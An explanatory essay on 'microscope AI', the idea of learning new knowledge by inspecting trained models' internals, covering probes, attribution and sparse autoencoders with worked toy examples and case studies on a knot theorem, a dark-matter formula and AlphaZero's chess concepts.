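# Extracting Superhuman Knowledge by Inspecting a Model's Internals Instead of Querying It

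## The proposal and the tools it relies on

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a trained machine-learning model by studying its internals. People usually get knowledge from a model by querying it, which means giving it a question or some data and using the answer, prediction, chess move or proof it returns. Under this proposal, people train a model on data they want to understand, then examine the numbers inside it to find which regularities it learned. They apply that knowledge themselves, so the model never has to give advice or take actions.

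Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, explains the difference with Google Translate. People use Google Translate for its output, such as the English translation of a French sentence. To produce that output, the system has to encode a great deal about both languages, but users never see this knowledge. A microscope would be an interface to all of it. A linguist could use the microscope to learn something about French that no grammar book contains, without translating anything. The comparison appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah.

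Here, saying that a model "knows" something means that its internals encode the information and that its success at its task depends on that information. This does not imply that the model believes or understands anything.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates its name. In January 2015 Olah published *Visualizing Representations*, an essay on making pictures of what happens inside neural networks. Each layer of a network transforms the data into a new form, which Olah calls a representation. These representations often have hundreds of dimensions, so nobody can look at them directly. Olah used t-SNE, which flattens them to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points close together.

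His pictures could reveal facts about either the data or the network. One was a map of English Wikipedia, drawn from a network that had learned to predict which words occur in a stretch of text. It showed that most Wikipedia articles fall into a few large clusters, such as sports, music and films. The size of the sports cluster surprised him, but individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons all get their own articles. Another picture came from a network that translated English into French, and it showed that the network's representation of a whole sentence depended mostly on the first word. The network was about to produce the first word of its translation at that moment, so the picture isn't evidence that English sentences get most of their meaning from their first word.

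Olah compared studying such pictures to looking through a telescope, which teaches us something about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars. He added that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, and that most of what people learn about networks from representations comes from unexpected behaviour. The comparison also raises a problem he did not press, since someone who sees an odd speck through an unfamiliar telescope cannot tell at a glance whether it is a star or a scratch.

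The essay thanks the writer and researcher Michael Nielsen for persuading Olah to take interactive visualisation seriously. Nielsen and Shan Carter developed their own version of the idea in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They contrast using a computer as an oracle that answers people's problems with using it to gain new ways of thinking, as earlier generations did with algebra and maps. Their main demonstration was a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which could produce a letter of 4,096 pixels from 40 numbers. They averaged each of those numbers over some bold fonts and subtracted the average over some fonts that were not bold. The difference gave a direction along which other letters also became bolder. The results were crude, but better in one respect than simply thickening every stroke. The network lowered the crossbar of a capital A, which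 preserved the white space above it. Professional type designers do the same, and nobody had programmed the rule.

Type designers already knew the rule. Carter and Nielsen wondered whether a model trained only on paintings from before cubism might contain the principles of cubism, which someone could discover there. They thought this was beyond the models of 2017 but a worthwhile goal for later ones.

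By 2019 Olah was leading the Clarity team at OpenAI, which worked on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and the idea had gained a second purpose as an alternative to building agents. Agents are systems that choose and carry out actions in the world, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns them. Olah objected that people in AI safety had simply accepted that somebody must build agents, when people could instead get knowledge from a model that they only inspect. Nick Cammarata, another interpretability researcher, coined the name "microscope AI", and Olah has credited much of the thinking to Carter and Nielsen. Hubinger's post lists four ways interpretability might help with safety, in Olah's order of importance, and microscopes come last because Olah expected agents to outcompete them. He also expected the concepts inside models to become alien at some point beyond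 human-level performance.

The proposal got its most compact statement from Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. It has two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimisation (a condition meant to keep out deception).
2. Use the same tools to work out what the model learned about the data, and let that guide human decisions.

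The end product is a better-informed person. Hubinger set this against the usual ambition of building a system that makes the decisions itself.

### How the term broadened

Later writers kept the second step and mostly dropped the first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "microscope AI" for any application of interpretability to knowledge discovery. Researchers train a network to model a data set, then interpret the network to learn about the predictors it found, some of which may be new. The motivation is that older methods of finding patterns in data typically assume linear relationships and rely on what the analyst already believes. Neural networks avoid both limits, but until recently nobody could interpret the patterns they found.

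This definition does not require checking a model for optimisation, and it does not exclude agents. The survey's leading example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Researchers extracted chess concepts from it to teach to grandmasters. AlphaZero picks moves to win, so it is hardly a passive predictor. Another example is a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which revealed how facial features affect judgments. In a third, researchers used a language model to turn psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, then generated hypotheses from the graph. As described, that knowledge comes from the language model's output, which makes the work a kind of querying. Fitting the definition therefore does not show that anyone has learned something from a model's internals.

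The survey also concedes that most scientists cannot do this work yet. It requires skill in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a significant new pattern, and few people have all three.

Publications from 2026 describe the same aim under several other names. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call it learning from the learners and argue that if networks form representations of physical systems that outperform human models, people should try to extract the principles those representations contain. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses the terms "explainability for discovery" and "knowledge extraction". Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, briefly discuss learning from superhuman models and describe interpretability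 as a way to pass knowledge from machines back to humans. The idea has nearly disappeared from the AI safety literature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey interpretability for AI safety in fifteen chapters, none of them on scientific discovery.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) describe the same aim but doubt that inspecting a model's internals will achieve it. They grant that the idea is inviting, since the computations inside a good predictor might mirror the mechanisms of the world, and reading those computations would then reveal the mechanisms. But they object that interpretability explains the model, not the world. If training never pushed the model towards the real mechanism, the model doesn't contain it, which makes this a more worrying version of Olah's scratch on the lens. They conclude that people should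 build explanatory structure into models from the start.

### Activations

The raw material for every reading is a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A toy network is enough to show what they are. Suppose it forecasts how far a river will rise from two inputs, the day's rainfall $x_1$ and the day's snowmelt $x_2$. Between input and output sit two units:

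$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$$

The forecast is $y=2h_1+h_2$. On an autumn day with rainfall 3 and snowmelt 1, the activations are $h=(3,2)$ and the forecast is 8. On a spring day with rainfall 1 and snowmelt 3, the activations are $h=(3,0)$ and the forecast is 6. The multipliers and constants in these formulas are the network's weights. Training sets them once, whereas the activations change with every input.

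Anyone can read this network by eye. The first unit tracks the total amount of water, and the second tracks how far rain exceeds snowmelt. Large models have thousands of activations in each of many layers, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting units one by one reveals little. Researchers instead use a handful of tools, and they rely on three of them for much of the work.

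### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Someone who suspects that the river network encodes the season collects its activations for many days, labels each day "autumn" or "not autumn", and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 for autumn days and near 0 for the rest. Say the fit gives $w=(0.5,\,1)$ and $b=-2.5$. For the autumn day, $w\cdot h+b=1.5+2-2.5=1$, and $p$ is about 0.73. For the spring day the sum is $-1$ and $p$ is about 0.27. The network never received a calendar, yet its activations carry some information about the season.

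The vector $w$ is also a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call a direction that represents one concept a concept vector. The projection of $h$ onto $w$, $w\cdot h/\lVert w\rVert$, measures how strongly the concept is present. It is about 3.1 on the autumn day and 1.3 on the spring day. Carter and Nielsen's bolding direction was also a concept vector, but they found it by subtracting averages instead of training a classifier.

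Barez and colleagues recount that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when it revealed many kinds of information in language models' activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. They also warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. A probe shows that information is available, but not whether the model uses it. For example, suppose we change the river network's last step to $y=2h_1$, so that the forecast ignores the second unit. Both days then get a forecast of 6 and the season makes no difference to it, but the probe still returns 0.73 and 0.27.

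Probes are also limited as a tool for discovery. People have to label the examples, and they can't do this for a concept that no human has, so a probe on its own can find only what people already knew to look for.

### Attribution

Attribution asks how much each part of the input contributed to one particular output. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. On the autumn day both units are active, so the network's formula reduces to $y=3x_1+x_2-2$, and the gradient is

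$$\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1},\;\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2}\right)=(3,\,1)$$

A little more rain would raise the forecast three times as much as the same amount of extra snowmelt. On the spring day, the second unit is off and the gradient is $(2,2)$, so the two have equal effects. An attribution holds for only one input, so a general claim about what drives a model requires attributions for many inputs.

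Multiplying each gradient by its input gives scores of 9 for rain and 1 for snowmelt. These add up to 10, although the forecast was only 8. A method called integrated gradients, one of those that Vinuesa and colleagues recommend, removes the discrepancy by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x^0$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x^0_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

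With a completely dry day as the baseline, the first unit stays off for the first quarter of the path, which lowers the average gradients to 2.5 and 0.5. Rain now scores 7.5 and snowmelt 0.5, which add up to 8, as they should. The split still depends on which baseline the analyst chooses.

Attribution to inputs is a borderline case between reading and querying. It needs the gradient, which is computed from the network's weights, but it identifies only which inputs mattered and doesn't examine the representation in between. Applying the same calculation to internal units shows which internal quantities the model relies on. In the river network, the first unit contributes $2\times3=6$ to the autumn forecast and the second contributes $1\times2=2$.

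### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, which makes it the natural tool for finding things that nobody has named. It is a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

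Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so training pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation vector from few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an SAE for the river network has three features, whose decoder directions are $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$, with constants of zero and $\lambda=0.1$. It could rebuild the autumn activations $(3,2)$ exactly, using the features at strengths 3, 0 and 2. The error would be 0 and the activity penalty 0.5, for a total loss of 0.5. It could also use the middle feature alone, at strength 3.6. That gives $(2.88,\,2.16)$, with a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.36, for a total of 0.40. The simpler description has the lower loss, even though it is slightly inaccurate.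 The spring activations $(3,0)$ need only the first feature, at strength 3. So one feature responds to days like the autumn one and another to days like the spring one, even though the SAE was given no season labels.

In practice, an SAE has far more features than the layer has activations. The working theory is that models store more concepts than they have units by overlapping them, which is called superposition, and that a sparse code can separate the concepts. By mid-2024, researchers could apply SAEs to models with billions of parameters. A person interprets a feature, usually by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, and names it after a known concept if it matches one. A feature that matches no known concept might be a discovery or an artefact of the SAE.

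*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes SAE features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls features and superposition a useful theory that "still isn't that tested". It also says that some concepts may occupy curved, multidimensional regions of activation space, which a list of single directions would split into pieces.

### What machines know and humans do not

All these tools find human knowledge as readily as any other kind, and most of what they find is human knowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two with a notation they credit to earlier work by Been Kim, a co-author. $M$ is what machines know, $H$ is what humans know, and $M\cap H$ is what both know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* studied this overlap, and its probes recovered many human chess concepts from a program that had never seen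 a human game. Such findings are good evidence that the tools work, but they don't teach chess players anything new about chess.

Microscope AI targets $M-H$, the knowledge that machines have and humans do not. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the same group's paper, calls it "machine-unique knowledge".

A superhuman score does not prove that $M-H$ contains anything. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long multiplication using a method that schoolchildren learn. Some of a model's advantage may likewise come from applying familiar ideas with more speed and memory. There is also no complete list of what is in $H$. A pattern missing from a database may still appear in an old textbook, or be obvious to people who work with the material every day but never wrote it down, as with the white space in a capital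 A.

So when someone announces that a model's internals have yielded new knowledge, there are four tests to apply.

1. Was the candidate found in the internals? If researchers got it from the model's predictions or from its text, the finding may be excellent, but it is a success for querying. Some cases are mixed, and then the question is how much the inspection contributed.

2. Was it new to humans? A search of the literature helps, and so does asking experts, who may recognise at once what a database lacks.

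3. Did anyone put it in terms people can use? A direction in a space of a thousand dimensions is knowledge to nobody until someone turns it into an equation, a chess lesson or a thing to look for under a microscope. Orgad and colleagues point out that an explanation can be accurate about the model and still be no use to the person who receives it.

4. Was it confirmed outside the model? A proof would do it, or an experiment, or data from another source. *Interpreting "Interpretability"* holds a discovery made through a model to the same reasoning as any other scientific discovery, and there is good reason not to relax that. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues with models trained on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, and probing showed that they had failed to internalise Newtonian mechanics. An astronomer who took the law of gravity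 from their activations, without checking it against the sky, would have got it wrong.

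## A knot theorem and a dark-matter formula read off trained networks

A mathematical proof is the strictest outside check on a discovery. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained networks on two problems in pure mathematics, worked out what the predictions depended on, and proved a theorem in each case. Most of the team worked at DeepMind. The others were András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, who study knots, and Geordie Williamson, who works on representation theory, the study of linear symmetry.

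### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if someone could pull one into the shape of the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string moves.

The signature, written σ, is an invariant from algebra. Every knot forms the edge of some two-sided surface, roughly as a wire loop forms the edge of a soap film. A symmetric matrix records how much loops drawn on that surface wind around one another. The signature is the number of the matrix's positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones, and for a knot it is always even. An untangled loop has signature 0. The trefoil, the simplest knot that can't be untangled, has signature 2 in one of its mirror-image forms and −2 in the other.

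The geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, called hyperbolic, that space has exactly one natural geometry of constant negative curvature, so any volume or length measured in it is a property of the knot. Close to the string, the space narrows into an endless tube called the cusp. A cross-section of the cusp is a flat torus, which is a parallelogram with its opposite edges glued together. The meridian is a curve on this torus that goes once around the string, and the longitude is a curve that runs once along it. Each curve corresponds to a straight step across the flat surface, whose length and direction are given by a complex number, called the meridional translation μ for the meridian and the longitudinal translation λ for the longitude. By convention λ is real, so three real numbers describe the cusp: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

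The two families of invariants come from different branches of mathematics, and the team suspected an undiscovered link between them. They found one, which DeepMind (2021) said existing theory had not suggested.

### From a prediction to a theorem

The team used software to compute geometric invariants for a large set of random knots, then trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict each knot's signature from these invariants. The network gave the right signature for 78% of knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. So the invariants carry information about the signature.

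To find out which measurements mattered, the team used gradient attribution, averaged over the whole data set of $N$ knots:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the network's prediction error and $x_i$ is one of the inputs. The three inputs that describe the cusp stood out with high values of $r_i$. A new network given only those three did as well as the first.

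The mathematicians then looked for a simple quantity built from the three numbers, and defined the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)=\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Re}(\mu)^2+\mathrm{Im}(\mu)^2}$$

A path that leaves the meridian at a right angle eventually returns to it, having gone once along the knot and some number of turns around it. That number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope. For an invented cusp with $\lambda=10$ and $\mu=0.5+i$, the slope is $5/1.25=4$. The signature is usually close to half the slope, so one would guess 2. A straight-line model that used only the slope scored 78%, the same as the original network.

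The team's first conjecture was that twice the signature and the slope never differ by much more than the knot's hyperbolic volume. For some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, and every hyperbolic knot $K$:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K)+c_2$$

The conjecture was false, even though several large data sets supported it. These included about 1.7 million knots from a census of all those with up to 16 crossings, and about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings. The team found counterexamples among knots they built by closing up braids that repeat one pattern of twists, a kind that random sampling would hardly ever produce.

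To repair the statement they brought in another input that had scored fairly high in the attribution, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop. The theorem they proved has a single constant $c$ that works for every hyperbolic knot:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The injectivity radius rarely gets very small, so the extra factor rarely gets very large. The data show that $c$ must be at least 0.23392, and the team thought 0.3 might be enough. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), by Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Nenad Tomašev, gives the full proof. The theorem also implies that the signature limits which surgeries on a knot can produce a space without hyperbolic geometry.

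### How much the network contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. The team's figures partly support him, because a pattern that a straight line can fit as well as a network with 900 hidden units can is not subtle.

However, the straight line appeared only after somebody thought of dividing λ by μ. A linear fit to the raw measurements would not have found it, because the slope isn't a linear function of them. A patient statistician could have tried ratios and products until one worked, but the network saved some of that search by cutting the list of candidates to three. Its score also gave the team a target. Once the slope alone reached 78%, they knew they had captured everything the network was using to get that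 score. Davis is probably right that older methods could have led to the theorem, but nobody had found it before.

He also disliked the claim that the network guides intuition, because he thought it mostly marks many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. Williamson does not answer him directly in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), but he argues that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might lie. The disagreement seems to be largely about words, since knowing which conjectures are worth studying is a good part of what mathematicians mean by intuition.

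For microscope AI, a more serious limitation is that nobody read the hidden layers. The gradients passed through them but produced only a ranking of inputs, and people invented the natural slope. The theorem easily passes the tests of novelty, usability and confirmation, but the knowledge came only partly from the network's internals.

### The Kazhdan–Lusztig conjecture

Davis conceded that deep learning had a much larger role in the paper's second result, though he thought it similar in kind to what experimental mathematicians had done for decades. The result concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, each of which belongs to a pair of permutations. In several important cases, these polynomials govern the structure of the building blocks of representation theory. Each pair also has a graph, the Bruhat interval, whose nodes are the permutations between the two and whose edges join permutations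 that differ by a swap of two items. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that the unlabeled graph determines the polynomial.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph, then used gradients to find the nodes that mattered most. Swaps involving the first or last item appeared among them more often than chance would explain, although the network had never received the labels that identify those swaps. This led the mathematicians to split each interval into a hypercube and a piece that looks like an interval of smaller permutations. They proved a formula that computes the polynomial from these two parts, but finding that particular split requires the labels, so the theorem did not settle the conjecture. They also conjectured that every hypercube split gives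 the right answer, and checked this on about 3 million intervals, plus more than 130,000 larger ones.

In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024), Barkley and Gaetz proved the formula for intervals that start at the unscrambled order. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) proved a related conjecture for one class of splits. In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture itself, one of many results announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

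The hypercube formula still matters. If it holds for every split, invariance follows for permutations, but proving invariance would not prove the formula. Libedinsky (2026), in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*, notes the announced proof of invariance but still lists the problem of defining the polynomials directly from the structure of the interval as wide open. The 2021 formula would solve that problem for permutations.

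### Automating the search

In *PatternMiner* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and colleagues had a language-model agent carry out the whole procedure. The agent generates mathematical examples, trains small models on them, interprets the models, states a conjecture and searches for counterexamples, which it uses in the next round. It produced new theorems on four of the five open-ended problems in algebraic combinatorics they tried.

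Most of the novelty came from outside the interpretation step, at least on the problem described most fully. That problem asks when certain counting numbers, called Schubert structure constants, are zero. Transformers trained on examples led the agent to a condition mathematicians already knew, and a search for informative features of the permutations led to another known condition. The new results on that problem began with mined hard cases and direct computation. The agent also needed a push from a person at a decisive point, when it kept finding isolated examples and had not looked for a construction that covered every size. When the agent used sparse autoencoder features for prediction, they did no better than random projections of the same activations (0.9854 against 0.9855, where 1 is perfect).

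In a controlled comparison, evidence from interventions on a model's internals helped the agent choose the right components and write a mathematical rule that generalised better.

### Fitting a formula to a network's messages

Physicists have looked further inside the network. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues built networks with an intermediate quantity that people might be able to interpret, then fitted an equation to it.

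They used graph networks, which treat a physical system as a set of objects that influence one another in pairs. For every pair, one small network $\phi^e$ takes the properties of both objects and computes a list of numbers called a message. Each object adds up the messages it receives, and a second small network $\phi^v$ turns the total into a prediction about that object:

$$e_{ij}=\phi^e(v_i,v_j),\qquad \hat y_i=\phi^v\Big(v_i,\;\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}\Big)$$

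This has the same form as Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration depends on its mass and on the sum of the forces acting on it. But the design doesn't require the messages to equal the forces. Each message had 100 numbers, and ordinary training spread the information about the force across all of them in an unreadable way.

So the team added a penalty on the size of the messages, like the penalty on feature activity in a sparse autoencoder. In simulations of particles moving in a plane, this pushes the network to use about two of the 100 numbers, because a force in a plane has two components. The network still has to recover the total force from a sum of messages, so each message will probably be a rotated or stretched copy of the true force. The team found this for most of the force laws they simulated.

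They then used symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits a set of numbers. The program starts with short random formulas made from operations such as addition, division and powers. It keeps the ones that fit best, alters and recombines them, and repeats this many times. Longer formulas nearly always fit a little better, so the team looked for the point where a small increase in length greatly reduced the error.

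The network makes this search feasible by splitting the problem in two. Suppose the program has to try a million formulas to find the right message function and another million to find the right final step. If it had only the system's inputs and outputs, it would have to search for both at once, which could take a million times a million attempts. With the network's messages as data, it can fit each part separately, which takes only two million.

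The team first recovered force laws they had put into the simulations themselves. Then they tried a problem where they did not know the answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict the overdensity δ at a halo, which is how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. The network learned to predict δ from the masses, positions and velocities of a halo and its neighbours, using data from a set of cosmological simulations called Quijote. Symbolic regression on its parts gave

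$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r$ its position, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. In words, each neighbour adds an amount that grows with its mass and fades with distance, and the halo's own mass rescales the total. The formula that the team had made by hand for comparison simply adds up the masses of all neighbours within a fixed distance, about 100 million light years. The learned formula has a gradual fade in place of that sharp cut-off.

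| Way of predicting δ | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same constant for every halo | 0.421 |
| Formula made by hand | 0.121 |
| Learned formula without masses | 0.120 |
| Learned formula with masses | 0.088 |

The best formula's error is 27% lower than that of the handmade one. It also generalized better than the network it was drawn from. When the team withheld the halos in the densest surroundings from training and then tested on them, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula had left out whatever the network had overfitted to its training data, so it describes the network imperfectly but describes those halos more accurately.

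### Newton's law from the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to real orbits. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They did not give it the masses of these bodies, so it had to learn them along with the force between the bodies. Symbolic regression on the learned force returned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance.

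This seems to conflict with the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose models predicted orbits well without having internalised Newtonian mechanics. The results probably differ because of what each team built into its models. Lemos and colleagues assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion, and that physics works the same in every place and direction. That left the network almost nothing to learn except the force between two bodies, and the design ensured that this force would appear in a known part of the model. Their success therefore supports Posner and colleagues, who want people to put explanatory structure into models from the start. Since it came more than 300 years after Newton, it is evidence that the method works, not a discovery.

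Some later work runs the equation search directly on data, without a network. In *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning*, Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues (2023) searched simulated data on galaxy clusters for a better way to estimate a cluster's mass. Correcting for the concentration of a cluster's gas reduced the scatter in the estimates by 20 to 30% for large clusters. The formula is new and useful, but people found it without reading a model's internals.

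### Why these problems were favourable

Both main cases had few inputs, and people already knew what each one meant. When attribution highlighted the meridional translation, Lackenby and Juhász had already spent years thinking about such quantities. When the equation search returned an $M$ and a distance, nobody had to work out what they stood for. The answers were also short. If the signature had depended on 40 measurements in some tangled way, the same attribution would have marked all 40 as important without leading to a theorem.

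Data were also easy to generate, since software can compute invariants for a million knots. Davies and colleagues say their approach requires large data sets and patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their agent.

The knot result has been checked more rigorously than the dark-matter formula. The knot team's first conjecture fitted most of their data but was wrong, which they discovered only because they could construct difficult test cases. They then proved a revised version for every hyperbolic knot. The dark-matter formula has been tested against other simulated halos. Those simulations use gravity that physicists already understand, so the formula can only summarise consequences of known physics, though more compactly than anyone had before. Testing it on real halos would be much harder because telescopes cannot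 see dark matter directly.

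## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the four grandmasters

A chess program is harder to interpret than the knot and dark-matter networks, because it turns a simple board into thousands of activations and no one expects a short formula to explain a good move. But chess suits the experiment well in other ways, since programs have outplayed the best humans for decades and centuries of recorded games give a fair idea of what people know. Schut and colleagues used chess to attempt the whole microscope AI proposal. They searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

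### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. It has 20 blocks between input and output, each of which adds a correction to the activations it receives from the previous block. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so nobody programmed in the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

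The search uses the network to look ahead. It works its way down a tree of moves and replies, over and over, and each time it needs a rule for which move to try next. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the rule for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. In position $s$, the search tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

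$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ measures how well the move has turned out so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has tried one move 100 times and no others, and the network gave that move a probability of 0.6. Its bonus has shrunk to about $0.06c$. An untried move with a probability of only 0.05 has a bonus of $0.5c$, so the search will probably try it soon.

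The search ends with one preferred line, a sequence of moves for both sides, and many others that it explored and rejected. The move AlphaZero plays can therefore differ from the one the network first rated highest. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for known chess concepts in AlphaZero before anyone searched it for new ones. For *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, they wrote 116 concepts as small computer functions and took more from the evaluation formula of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They trained probes for these concepts at every block and at many points in AlphaZero's training. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the finished network, the probes' accuracy typically stopped rising by about the tenth block. The remaining blocks were either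 choosing the move or computing things that weren't on the list. The team also broke the activations into parts without using labels, but could not explain most of the parts from the later blocks. They ended by asking whether people could also learn something new from the network.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reported similar findings for a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, and linked the concepts to the program's behaviour. Schut's team, which included McGrath and four co-authors from the AlphaZero probing study, took up that study's closing question.

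### From rejected lines to a concept vector

Nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has, so the team used AlphaZero's search in place of labels. When the search prefers one line to another, there is usually a reason, and the same reason may apply in many positions. The team looked for a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer along which the chosen line scores higher than the rejected line at every step:

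$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot h_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot h_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Here $h_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $h_t^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The optimisation minimises $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. This forces most entries to zero, so the vector relies on few activations.

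Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are $(3,1,2)$ on the chosen line and $(1,1,1)$ on the rejected line, and after two moves they are $(4,0,2)$ and $(2,1,2)$. The differences are $(2,0,1)$ and $(2,-1,0)$. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so this example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line. The vectors $(0,-1,1)$ and $(0.5,0,0)$ both meet this requirement at each step. The method selects the second because the absolute values of its entries sum to 0.5, compared with 2 for the first.

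Some good plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the inequality is reversed. To reduce noise, the team also compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, including some that diverged from it only after a move or two.

Finding such a vector does little to show that it represents a concept. The layer the team studied most has 16,384 activations, and a pair of lines gives only one constraint per move, so some vector will separate almost any two lines, even if they differ for no interesting reason. The evidence has to come from what the vector does in other positions.

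In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues describe an amplification test, which checks whether a direction affects play. The simplest such test replaces the activations $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of it is added, and runs the rest of the network as usual. A shift towards moves that fit the concept shows that the direction has some influence on the network's choices, which an ordinary probe can't establish.

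The team decided where to search for new concepts by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They fed positions from both through the network and computed the rank of the activations at several layers, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them all. At layer 19, the end of the main stack, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. At layer 23, which helps choose the move, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The ranks of the positions themselves were nearly equal, at 728 and 730, so more varied positions in AlphaZero's games don't explain the gap. The team took the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human play. That is a reasonable starting point, but the 412 extra directions at layer 19 are not 412 separate ideas, and some may reflect odd positions that arise only when both players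 are machines.

They also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. They took two versions from its training, 75 points apart on the Elo scale for rating chess players, and kept positions from its games where the two disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions require fairly fine judgment.

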